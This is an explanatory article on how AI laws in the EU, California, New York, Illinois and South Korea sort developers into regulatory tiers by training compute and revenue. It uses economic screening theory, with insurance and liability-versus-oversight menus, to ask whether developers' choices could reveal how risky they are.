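# Self-selection of AI developers into regulatory tiers based on compute and other verifiable activity

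## What problem are regulatory tiers meant to solve?

A regulatory tier is a set of duties that applies only to one group of developers or models. Under several recent AI laws, most developers face light rules or none, while a few, usually those that train the largest models, must test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft or report serious incidents to a government agency. Lawmakers mostly decide who belongs in the strict tier by setting an activity threshold, which is a cutoff for a measurable quantity such as the computing power used to train a model or the developer's revenue.

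Regulatory tiers are much older than AI. In the United States, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under labour law, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, cites both examples and gives the principle behind them, proportionality. Duties should match the risk, and a firm should have the resources to carry them out. A large company can easily afford months of safety testing that could put a start-up out of business, and if the start-up's models are harmless, the public gains nothing from the testing.

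A regulator would therefore like strict rules for risky developers and light ones for everybody else. The difficulty lies in telling them apart.

### What developers know and regulators do not

In economics, a firm's type is what it privately knows about itself and the regulator wants to learn. Here, a developer's type is mainly how likely its models are to cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers differ by degrees, but the reasoning is easier to follow with only two types, safe and risky.

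Developers hold most of the relevant evidence. They know what data they used, how they trained the model and what went wrong in testing. Trade-secret protection often lets them withhold this information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well their safeguards work.

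An agency that sees only a developer's published documents can misjudge how fast the developer is moving, as a case from November 2026 shows. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The models behind the speed-up were internal and unreleased, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported, so outsiders could not have tested them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it was commercially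 sensitive and might help others to go faster. Anthropic had invited METR in, however, and the finding concerns the pace of development rather than the risk of harm.

The developer's own knowledge is limited too. In 2025 several companies announced extra safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a danger threshold. A developer often has only a well-informed guess about its own type, but that guess matters for regulation because it is better than anyone else's.

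A regulator can't identify risky developers just by asking them, if nobody checks the answers. Suppose the strict tier costs a developer $20 million a year and the light tier almost nothing (the figures are invented). Asked whether their models are dangerous, safe and risky developers will both answer "no" to save the $20 million. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a provider that knows its own type may misreport it to get a better outcome. A light tier that relies on unchecked answers suffers from adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme to attract the types its designers did not mean it for.

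### Why regulators look for something they can count

Nobody can check the answers against risk itself, because risk can't be observed before the harm happens. Computing power, revenue and spending are easier to check, because they leave invoices, contracts and accounts that someone can, at least in principle, use to add them up.

AI laws mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, so multiplying it by running time gives the total FLOP. For example, an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

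Two compute thresholds come up often: 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded. At the A100's rated speed, reaching the lower threshold takes about a thousand chips running for a year, and the higher one about ten thousand. An ordinary laptop would need about 300,000 years for the first and 3 million for the second, figures scaled down from a comparison in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at about $7 million and $70 million in 2024 prices. These estimates cover only the final large training run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

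In practice, chips run well below their rated speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. Leaked figures cited by Transformer suggest that the training used 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, which would mean the chips did about a third of the work they theoretically could.

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative figure), have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had also used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

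Compute appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer has to budget for a training run and can therefore estimate the total before it starts. This lets a law attach duties to the training itself. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and nobody can count users before release. Outsiders may also be able to verify compute. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies renting out the chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design. Verification is harder for the general public. For many models, Epoch AI had too little information to calculate the total directly, and for some it worked backwards from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists another 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25, though it cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it.

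None of this makes compute a good measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues say that useful thresholds must strike "pragmatic compromises" between what ought to bring more scrutiny and what somebody can actually measure. They sort the candidates into four groups:

| Basis for the threshold | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Small firms can build very influential models |
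| The cost of development | Training compute | Says little about how people will use the model |
| The model | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Experts have yet to settle which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Known only after release, and hard to track for models anyone can download |

The quantities in the last two rows are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they arrive late or people measure them in different ways. In *Drawing Lines* (2023), an essay for Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, Rishi Bommasani favours tiers based on demonstrated impact and warns against using compute alone. He also concedes that no system existed for tracking how people used the models, and complains that secrecy about compute, test results and use "truly cripples" the design of any kind of tier.

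Heim and Koessler are more favorable to using compute, but they also call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is even looser. They therefore match the duty to the quality of the measure. A crude measure can justify light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government or running tests, and the test results can then determine whether more demanding ones should follow. The California group takes a similar view, that if lawmakers use compute thresholds at all, they may work best as an initial filter. On either view, crossing the threshold justifies a closer look at a developer but doesn't establish how dangerous it is.

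### Assignment by threshold and choice from a menu

Under a compute threshold, a developer chooses how large a model to train, mostly for commercial reasons, and that choice determines its tier. Income tax works similarly, since people choose what work to do and their income determines their bracket. A developer can keep a model small enough to qualify for lighter regulation, but with the same methods, less compute generally means a less capable model.

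With a menu, the regulator instead writes two or more sets of rules and lets each developer choose between them. One option might combine light reporting with full liability for any damage the model causes. The other might require months of outside testing and in return cap the damages. A menu need not include a compute figure, because the regulator hopes to learn something from each developer's choice.

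People say developers "self-select" into tiers under both thresholds and menus, but the two reveal different information. Crossing a threshold shows that a developer wanted a big model, while choosing from a well-designed menu can show how likely the developer thinks it is to cause harm, which is much closer to its type. The two compute lines above are both thresholds, and menus for AI developers are still mostly theoretical.

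### How a choice can reveal a type

Car insurance is the standard example. An insurer can't see who drives carefully, and asking doesn't help because everyone claims to. So it offers two policies. One costs $900 a year and covers everything. The other costs $500 a year but has a $3,000 deductible, so the driver pays the first $3,000 of damage after a crash. Suppose a careful driver has a 5% chance of a crash each year, a reckless driver has a 25% chance, and any crash does more than $3,000 of damage.

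With the cheap policy, the careful driver expects to pay $500 plus 5% of $3,000, or $650, which is less than the $900 for full cover. The reckless driver would expect to pay $500 plus 25% of $3,000, or $1,250, and does better with full cover. Each picks the policy meant for them, so the insurer can tell them apart by their choices, without asking them anything.

Economists call this screening, which means designing the options so that people's choices reveal their type. The result is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types choose differently. This separation is easily lost. If the insurer cuts the deductible to $1,000, the cheap policy costs the careful driver $550 on average and the reckless one $750. Both now prefer it to full cover, so the insurer learns nothing from their choice. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which different types choose the same option,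 as they did when every developer wrote "no" on the form.

Separation usually involves a loss. The careful driver carries a $3,000 risk that they might have paid to avoid. The designer of the menu may lose something too. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper on such menus, shows that a designer who wants the choice to reveal private beliefs must give up some money compared with offering everyone a single contract, although careful design can make the loss very small.

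In signalling, by contrast, the informed party moves first and voluntarily takes on a burden to show its type. A careful driver might pay for a device that records their braking and send the data to the insurer. A developer might give outside evaluators access, as Anthropic did with METR. This is informative only if the burden would be greater for a risky developer.

Singh and colleagues apply screening to AI. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its system performs on test data. If the regulator sets the terms well, providers that meet the standard expect to earn more than the fee, while those that fall short don't and so choose not to enter. The result assumes that providers rationally compare the fee with what they expect to earn. They also prove that such licences exist only for requirements with a certain mathematical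 form. Under these conditions, a regulator can sort providers without looking inside their models.

### What must hold for tiers to reveal risk

For a threshold to work, the measured activity has to correlate with risk. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, sorting developers by compute won't sort them by risk, even if everyone reports accurately.

The costs of the tiers also have to differ for safe and risky developers. In the insurance example, the deductible does this because the reckless driver expects to pay it five times as often. Liability for harm could do the same for AI developers, and so could a test that risky models are more likely to fail. A filing fee could not, since it costs safe and risky developers the same. Menus can't work without this condition, but it matters for thresholds too. If staying below the threshold costs risky developers less than safe ones,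 the strict tier will fill up with safe developers.

Finally, the regulator has to catch false reports often enough. If the strict tier costs $20 million a year and the penalty for lying to avoid it is $100 million, a developer that cares only about money will lie whenever it thinks the chance of being caught is below one in five. That chance may be close to zero if nobody else checks which developers are in scope. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier AI policy in New York let firms decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

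## Which tiers do AI laws now define, and who decides where a developer falls?

By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that place heavier duties on developers of the largest AI models. Each law uses a training-compute threshold and leaves developers to determine whether they have crossed it. The laws differ in whether a developer can contest its tier and in what a government can do when a developer misclassifies itself.

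| Law | Trigger | Who classifies first | Can the developer contest it? | What the upper tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable against these developers since August 2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | The developer, which must notify the Commission | Yes, by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
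| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 FLOP for a "frontier developer"; also more than $500 million in annual revenue for a "large" one | The developer, without filing anything | No set procedure | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | The developer; large ones file a statement | No set procedure | Same as California, plus the statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
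| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028) | Same as California | The developer; large ones file a statement | No set procedure | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026, with a grace period) | At least 10^26 FLOP, cutting-edge technology and a likely broad impact on fundamental rights | The developer | No set procedure for this tier; a help desk gives advice | Risk assessment and reduction, with results sent to a minister |

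President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the same number now appears in four of the five laws.

### The European Union's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Every developer of such a model (a "provider" in the Act) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their providers must also evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and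 protect the models against theft and misuse, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is therefore only evidence of capability under the Act, and a provider can try to rebut the presumption with better evidence.

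The provider must start the procedure by notifying the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, and must include information showing this, as the European Commission's *Article 52* page explains. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports, citing the Commission's guidelines, that developers reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so the duty can begin before training starts. For example, if a provider books 10,000 A100 chips for 20 weeks and expects them to run at a third of their rated speed, the run will pass 10^25 FLOP in its sixteenth week. The provider can calculate this on the day it signs the contract, so the two weeks start then.

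Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. Under Article 52.3 of the Act, the provider must demonstrate that the model's "specific characteristics" make it safe enough. If it cannot, the Commission must reject the argument and the model stays in the upper tier. Because the test concerns the model, it would not help to argue that the company is careful or can't afford the duties.

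The Commission can also designate a model itself if it learns of one with systemic risk that the provider has not reported. A scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can alert the Commission to models that may qualify. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence.

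No provider appears to have publicly contested its status by early December 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether providers accept the presumption, are contesting it in private or expect a challenge to fail.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left this part of the Act largely unchanged. The compute presumption and the right to argue against it both remain. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems (a separate category that depends on how people use a system), new bans, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, likewise describes an amendment that keeps the Act's basic approach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes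 that the Commission may revise the compute threshold, or add other measures of capability, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so the threshold could still change without another amendment of this kind.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not yet published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Both sets concern how providers carry out their duties, not which tier they belong in.

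### Two levels in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that far fewer public models have crossed than the EU's. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting a run into stages and counting only the first.

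Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The definition includes a person who "intends to use" that much compute, so at the start of a training run a developer's status depends on a plan that only the developer knows. Illinois uses nearly the same definition but leaves out the intent wording.

A frontier developer has fairly light duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a report that gives the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. The report need not include the developer's view of how dangerous the model is. The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.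 It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Only a "large frontier developer" must provide that information, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. In its release reports, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

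Revenue thus determines who has to disclose risk assessments. This fits the principle of proportionality, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory funded by investors could spend billions of dollars on training and stay in the lower tier, because investment isn't revenue. The affiliate rule does stop a big company from escaping the higher tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that earns nothing. In the law's opening findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

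SB 53 requires release reports from large developers only for models that used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. If he is right, the law doesn't require release reports for those models, however capable they are.

New York adopted the same definitions by amending its original law. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 set its threshold by what a developer spent on compute. Hochul and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to replace that threshold with the $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The duties are largely copied from California's, but New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours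 for reporting incidents and exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

New York's main addition is a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to identify the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It does not list compute or revenue, the two quantities that determine whether a company must file, among the required contents, but the office can require more information and write further rules.

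Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must file a disclosure statement every year from January 2027, whereas New York requires one every two years. The framework and audit requirements take effect in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their advanced models in all three states.

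### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but its risk-management duties apply only if the system also uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to have a broad and significant impact on fundamental rights, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). A developer whose system meets all three conditions has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk-management system, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

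The two extra conditions could make the tier match risk better than compute alone, but they also leave more to judgement. A developer can count operations, but it has to judge whether its technology is "cutting-edge" and whether its product will affect fundamental rights broadly, and it can easily convince itself that it falls outside the tier. The government has also read the criteria narrowly. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad met them. Yet Epoch AI had by then estimated xAI's Grok-3 at more than four times the compute threshold. Either the government doubted such outside estimates or it thought the other conditions excluded the model.

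The Act bases another requirement on revenue and user numbers. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue the year before, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Unlike the compute-based tiers, the user threshold measures actual use. All these rules have little practical effect for now, because the ministry is mostly holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year.

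### Developers mostly classify themselves

A developer first decides for itself whether any of these laws applies to it, and it has most of the figures it needs to decide. The laws differ in what records the developer leaves for others to check.

The EU requires the most from developers. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP must show the Commission that it does, and the Commission can intervene if the provider doesn't report this. But the Commission must first suspect that the model exceeds the threshold, and a provider that wrongly believes its model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to submit its calculation.

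California doesn't require developers to register. A company that concludes SB 53 doesn't cover it publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that is breaking the law by not publishing. New York and Illinois improve on this a little because both will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which lets rivals, journalists and employees see who is missing. Listed companies may also have a financial reason to check, since large developers split the cost of running the scheme and each pays more when another doesn't file.

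The audits in Illinois won't catch a developer that wrongly leaves itself out of the large frontier developer tier. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer in that tier hires an auditor to check whether it has complied with the section on frameworks and release reports. A company that has decided it isn't in the tier doesn't hire an auditor, so the audits cover only companies that have already placed themselves there.

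California's legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It should also align the definitions with any federal definition that suits the law's purpose.

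These aims conflict. Compute gives good early warning, but outsiders struggle to verify it, especially when a company trains on chips it owns. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for a listed company with audited accounts, but a fast-growing firm may not know until December whether it will pass $500 million. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would still have to pass.

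### Do any of these laws offer a choice that could reveal risk?

The five laws mostly assign duties to a developer by tier, based on the size of the model it trains and how much it earns. In three places the developer has something like a choice between regulatory options, and what a regulator could learn from that choice differs considerably among the three.

A provider's right to argue its case in the EU comes closest to a menu. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can accept the heavier duties or pay for evidence that its model is harmless. As an invented example, suppose the duties cost $20 million, the evidence costs $2 million, and the chance of persuading the Commission is 60% for a provider with a safe model and 5% for one with a risky model. Arguing would save the safe provider $12 million in duties on average and the risky provider $1 million. Only the safe provider would save more than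 the evidence costs, so a provider's decision to argue would be a sign that its model is safe.

This depends on the Commission being able to tell good evidence from bad. If a risky provider could win half the time, it would also argue, because it would expect to save $10 million. If the Commission rejected nearly every argument, neither safe nor risky providers would make one, and accepting the duties would reveal nothing about a provider's risk. There has been no public challenge so far, which could be because providers expect to be rejected or because every model above the threshold does pose systemic risk.

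The three US states offer a different option. Once the state has designated a federal rule on reporting incidents, a developer can meet its reporting duty by following that rule instead of the state's, if it declares that it intends to. But the federal rule must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and Illinois also requires equivalent audits. Because the two options carry nearly the same burden, safe and risky developers have no reason to choose differently, and a company would presumably pick whichever involves less paperwork. South Korea's law has no comparable option for its top tier.

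Developers have more choice over their safety frameworks. A large frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois decides for itself which capabilities it will treat as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them, and it must then comply with what it wrote. A strict promise should be easier for a safe developer to keep, because its models will seldom trigger it. In principle, the strictness of a framework could therefore signal how safe a developer is. But the laws give developers little reason to send that signal. A company that promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test risks a penalty if it breaks its word. A vaguer framework reduces that risk, and the company has the same legal duties either way.

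## When does a choice of rules make a risky developer reveal itself?

None of the five laws contains a menu of rules meant to reveal how risky a developer is. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out the conditions such a menu must meet, mostly by studying insurers and monopolies. A small example with invented figures shows how one could work for AI.

Suppose a safe developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and a risky one has a 10% chance. Each developer knows its own chance. The regulator knows that both kinds exist but can't tell them apart, so it offers two tracks. On the liability track, a developer faces few rules but must pay for all the harm it causes. On the oversight track, it pays no damages but must spend $40 million on outside testing, security and reporting.

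| Developer | Expected cost of liability | Cost of oversight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1% of $1 billion = $10 million | $40 million | Liability |
| Risky | 10% of $1 billion = $100 million | $40 million | Oversight |

The safe developer saves $30 million by accepting liability, and the risky one saves $60 million by accepting oversight. The regulator can tell which is which from their choices.

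The two developers would choose differently at any oversight cost between $10 million and $100 million, not just at $40 million. Below $10 million, both would choose oversight, and above $100 million, both would choose liability. But the regulator does need a rough idea of the risks. If risky developers had a 2% chance of causing harm, the range would shrink to $10–20 million, and nobody would choose a $40 million oversight track. The regulator might then see every developer on the liability track and wrongly conclude that they were all safe.

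### The three conditions

Let s be the safe developer's chance of causing harm, r the risky developer's chance, H the size of the harm and K the cost of oversight.

Incentive compatibility means that each type does best by choosing the option meant for it. The safe developer must prefer liability, so sH ≤ K. The risky developer must prefer oversight, so K ≤ rH. Together these give the range in the example:

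sH ≤ K ≤ rH

Participation means that each type prefers its option to giving up the business. If a developer expects to earn v before paying for liability or oversight, a safe one stays when v ≥ sH and a risky one stays when v ≥ K. A risky developer that expected to earn only $30 million would leave rather than spend $40 million on oversight. The regulator might welcome that, unless the developer moved to another country and kept building the same models there.

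Single crossing is the condition that makes separation possible at all. Think of an option as a fixed burden k plus a share x of the harm that the developer must pay for. An option then costs a developer with a chance p of causing harm

k + xpH

Cutting the share x by ten percentage points saves the safe developer $1 million on average and the risky one $10 million. The risky developer will therefore always accept a larger fixed burden k than the safe one to escape the same amount of liability. On a graph of k against x, the lines joining options that cost a developer the same are ten times as steep for the risky type, so a line for one type crosses a line for the other only once. This makes it possible to find two options that the two types rank in opposite orders. If the options differed only in a filing fee, both types would prefer the lower fee.

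The example also assumes that developers care only about average costs. A cautious safe developer might rather pay $40 million for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, and would then choose oversight, as the risky developer does. The regulator could deter the safe developer by raising the cost of oversight. If the risky developer is just as cautious, the range of oversight costs that separates the two moves up at both ends.

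### Insurance, monopolies and the price of the truth

The model goes back to Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). Customers in the model differ only in how likely they are to have an accident. They know their own chance and insurers don't, which Rothschild and Stiglitz call a "bald assumption". They found that one policy for everybody can't last in a competitive market, because a rival insurer can always offer slightly less cover at a slightly lower price, on terms that only low-risk customers prefer. The rival takes these profitable customers and leaves the original insurer with the high-risk ones.

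If the market reaches an equilibrium at all, high-risk customers buy full cover and low-risk customers buy partial cover, as in the car insurance example. In the AI example, liability works like the partial policy, because the safe developer accepts exposure to a loss it doesn't expect to suffer.

In this market, only low-risk customers lose from separation. They would pay a fair price for full cover but can't get it, while high-risk customers are no better off than if they were the only customers. The market may also fail to settle. When there are few high-risk customers, an insurer can undercut the separate policies with a single policy for everyone, but a rival can then lure away its low-risk customers. A regulator doesn't face this instability at home, where nobody else writes the rules, though it might if developers could easily move to a country with a different menu of rules.

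Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied the same reasoning to regulation. Their regulator sets a monopoly's price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports, under the same two constraints. The firm must not make a loss (participation), and it must not gain by misreporting its costs (incentive compatibility). A regulator can therefore ask a firm about itself if the consequences of each answer make telling the truth best for the firm. The revelation principle, a general result, shows that the regulator can't do better in this setting with a more complicated scheme.

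Honesty has a price, which Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, work out for two types of firm. Suppose a monopoly's cost is either $10 or $14 per unit, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm could claim to have high costs and pocket $4 on every unit it sold. To stop this, the regulator must let the firm earn at least as much by telling the truth:

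low-cost firm's profit ≥ high-cost firm's profit + cost difference × units sold at the high-cost firm's price

Economists call this extra profit an information rent. The regulator can reduce it by making the high-cost option less attractive. In Armstrong and Sappington's solution, the price for a high-cost firm is

high cost + [φ/(1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × cost difference

Here φ is the probability that the firm has low costs, and α is how much the regulator values a dollar of the firm's profit compared with a dollar for consumers. If both are one half, the price is $16 instead of $14. Suppose customers buy 60 units at $14 but only 40 at $16. A low-cost firm that lied would then gain $4 a unit on 40 units instead of 60, so its rent falls from $240 to $160. But whenever the firm really has high costs, its customers pay more than they should.

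The regulator in the AI example also rewards the risky developer for revealing itself. On the oversight track, the developer spends $40 million instead of the $100 million it would expect to pay in damages. If the regulator demanded more than $100 million, the developer would switch to liability. The reward requires no public money because the regulator provides it by waiving damages. This helps because an AI regulator, unlike Baron and Myerson's, usually can't pay subsidies. Amador and Bagwell (2022) study monopoly regulation without subsidies.

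Whether the deal is worthwhile depends on how much harm oversight prevents. If oversight cuts the risky developer's chance of causing harm from 10% to 5%, it prevents $50 million of expected harm at a cost of $40 million. If it prevents nothing, the victims lose their right to damages and the regulator learns only that the developer is risky. The developer's own care also matters. Armstrong and Sappington distinguish hidden information, such as a firm's costs, from hidden action, such as how hard its managers work. Care is a hidden action, and a developer with full liability has a financial reason to take it even when nobody is watching. That reason is weaker once the developer has paid to avoid liability, so overseers have to make up for the lost care.

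Sometimes a regulator can get a firm to tell the truth without paying it to, because a lie that helps the firm in one way hurts it in another. Suppose the regulator knows that a monopoly with low unit costs has higher fixed costs, perhaps because it bought better machines. A firm that exaggerated its unit costs would then also be understating its fixed costs, and would receive less compensation for them. With the figures above, and sales of 100 units at $10, neither type gains by lying if the fixed costs differ by between $240 and $400. An AI regulator might try something similar by publishing what developers tell it. A developer that called its model too weak to be dangerous would then also be telling its customers and investors that the model is weak.

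### When a developer can't pay for the harm

So far we have assumed that both developers could pay the full $1 billion. Suppose instead that each has only $300 million in assets and would go bankrupt if it owed more. Such firms have limited liability and are called "judgment-proof", because a court can't collect money they don't have. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that these firms disregard any liability beyond their assets. The paper describes the problem as acute for AI legal services, because the providers are often young companies with little money.

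The safe developer now expects to pay 1% of $300 million, or $3 million, and the risky one expects to pay 10%, or $30 million. Both amounts are below the $40 million cost of oversight, so both developers choose liability, and the regulator can't tell from their choices which one is risky. They pool even though each still knows its own risk and the risky developer is as dangerous as before.

The regulator could restore the separation by making oversight cheaper. If C is the most a developer can pay, the condition becomes

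sC ≤ K ≤ rC

With a limit of $300 million, a risky developer will reveal itself if oversight costs between $3 million and $30 million. A $40 million programme would presumably involve more testing than a $20 million one, but it is above that range. For a start-up with $50 million, oversight can cost at most $5 million. The regulator can never ask a risky developer to spend more than a tenth of its assets on oversight, however dangerous its models are.

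It is even harder to infer a developer's risk from its choice when developers differ in wealth. At an oversight cost of $40 million, a risky developer prefers oversight only if it has more than $400 million to lose. The oversight track therefore attracts rich, risky developers. Risky developers with less money join the safe ones on the liability track, where they face the fewest rules.

Large companies can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. A developer with $300 billion in assets, for example, could not pay for $1 trillion of harm caused by its models. If a safe developer of this size has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that harm and a risky one has a 1 in 10,000 chance, their expected payments are again $3 million and $30 million. Both choose liability, although they would have made different choices if they could pay for the full harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance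 Work?* (2025) asks whether the companies building the most advanced AI will be judgment-proof and whether their industry is too big to fail. A developer that expected a government rescue would have even less reason to worry about damages.

Under limited liability, developers are least likely to choose oversight when they can't pay for the harm they cause, which is also when regulators need oversight most. A risky developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would voluntarily buy $40 million of testing if the testing prevented $50 million of damage. The regulator would learn from the menu whom to watch, but liability alone would already have made the developer careful.

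### Fryer's audit menu

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal opinion piece, the economist Roland Fryer proposed using menus to regulate AI. Like Baron and Myerson, he starts from the gap between what firms know and what regulators can see. He thinks existing laws are fragmented and do harm of their own. He says he is working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because the legal risk wasn't worth it, even though the algorithms chose people on merit better than human judgement alone did.

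In Fryer's proposal, the safe firm makes the opposite choice from the one in the example above. It opens itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules. The risky firm avoids the auditor and accepts strict liability, so it pays for any harm it causes even if it wasn't careless, with penalties that match the real cost to society. We call this the audit menu and the earlier example the oversight menu.

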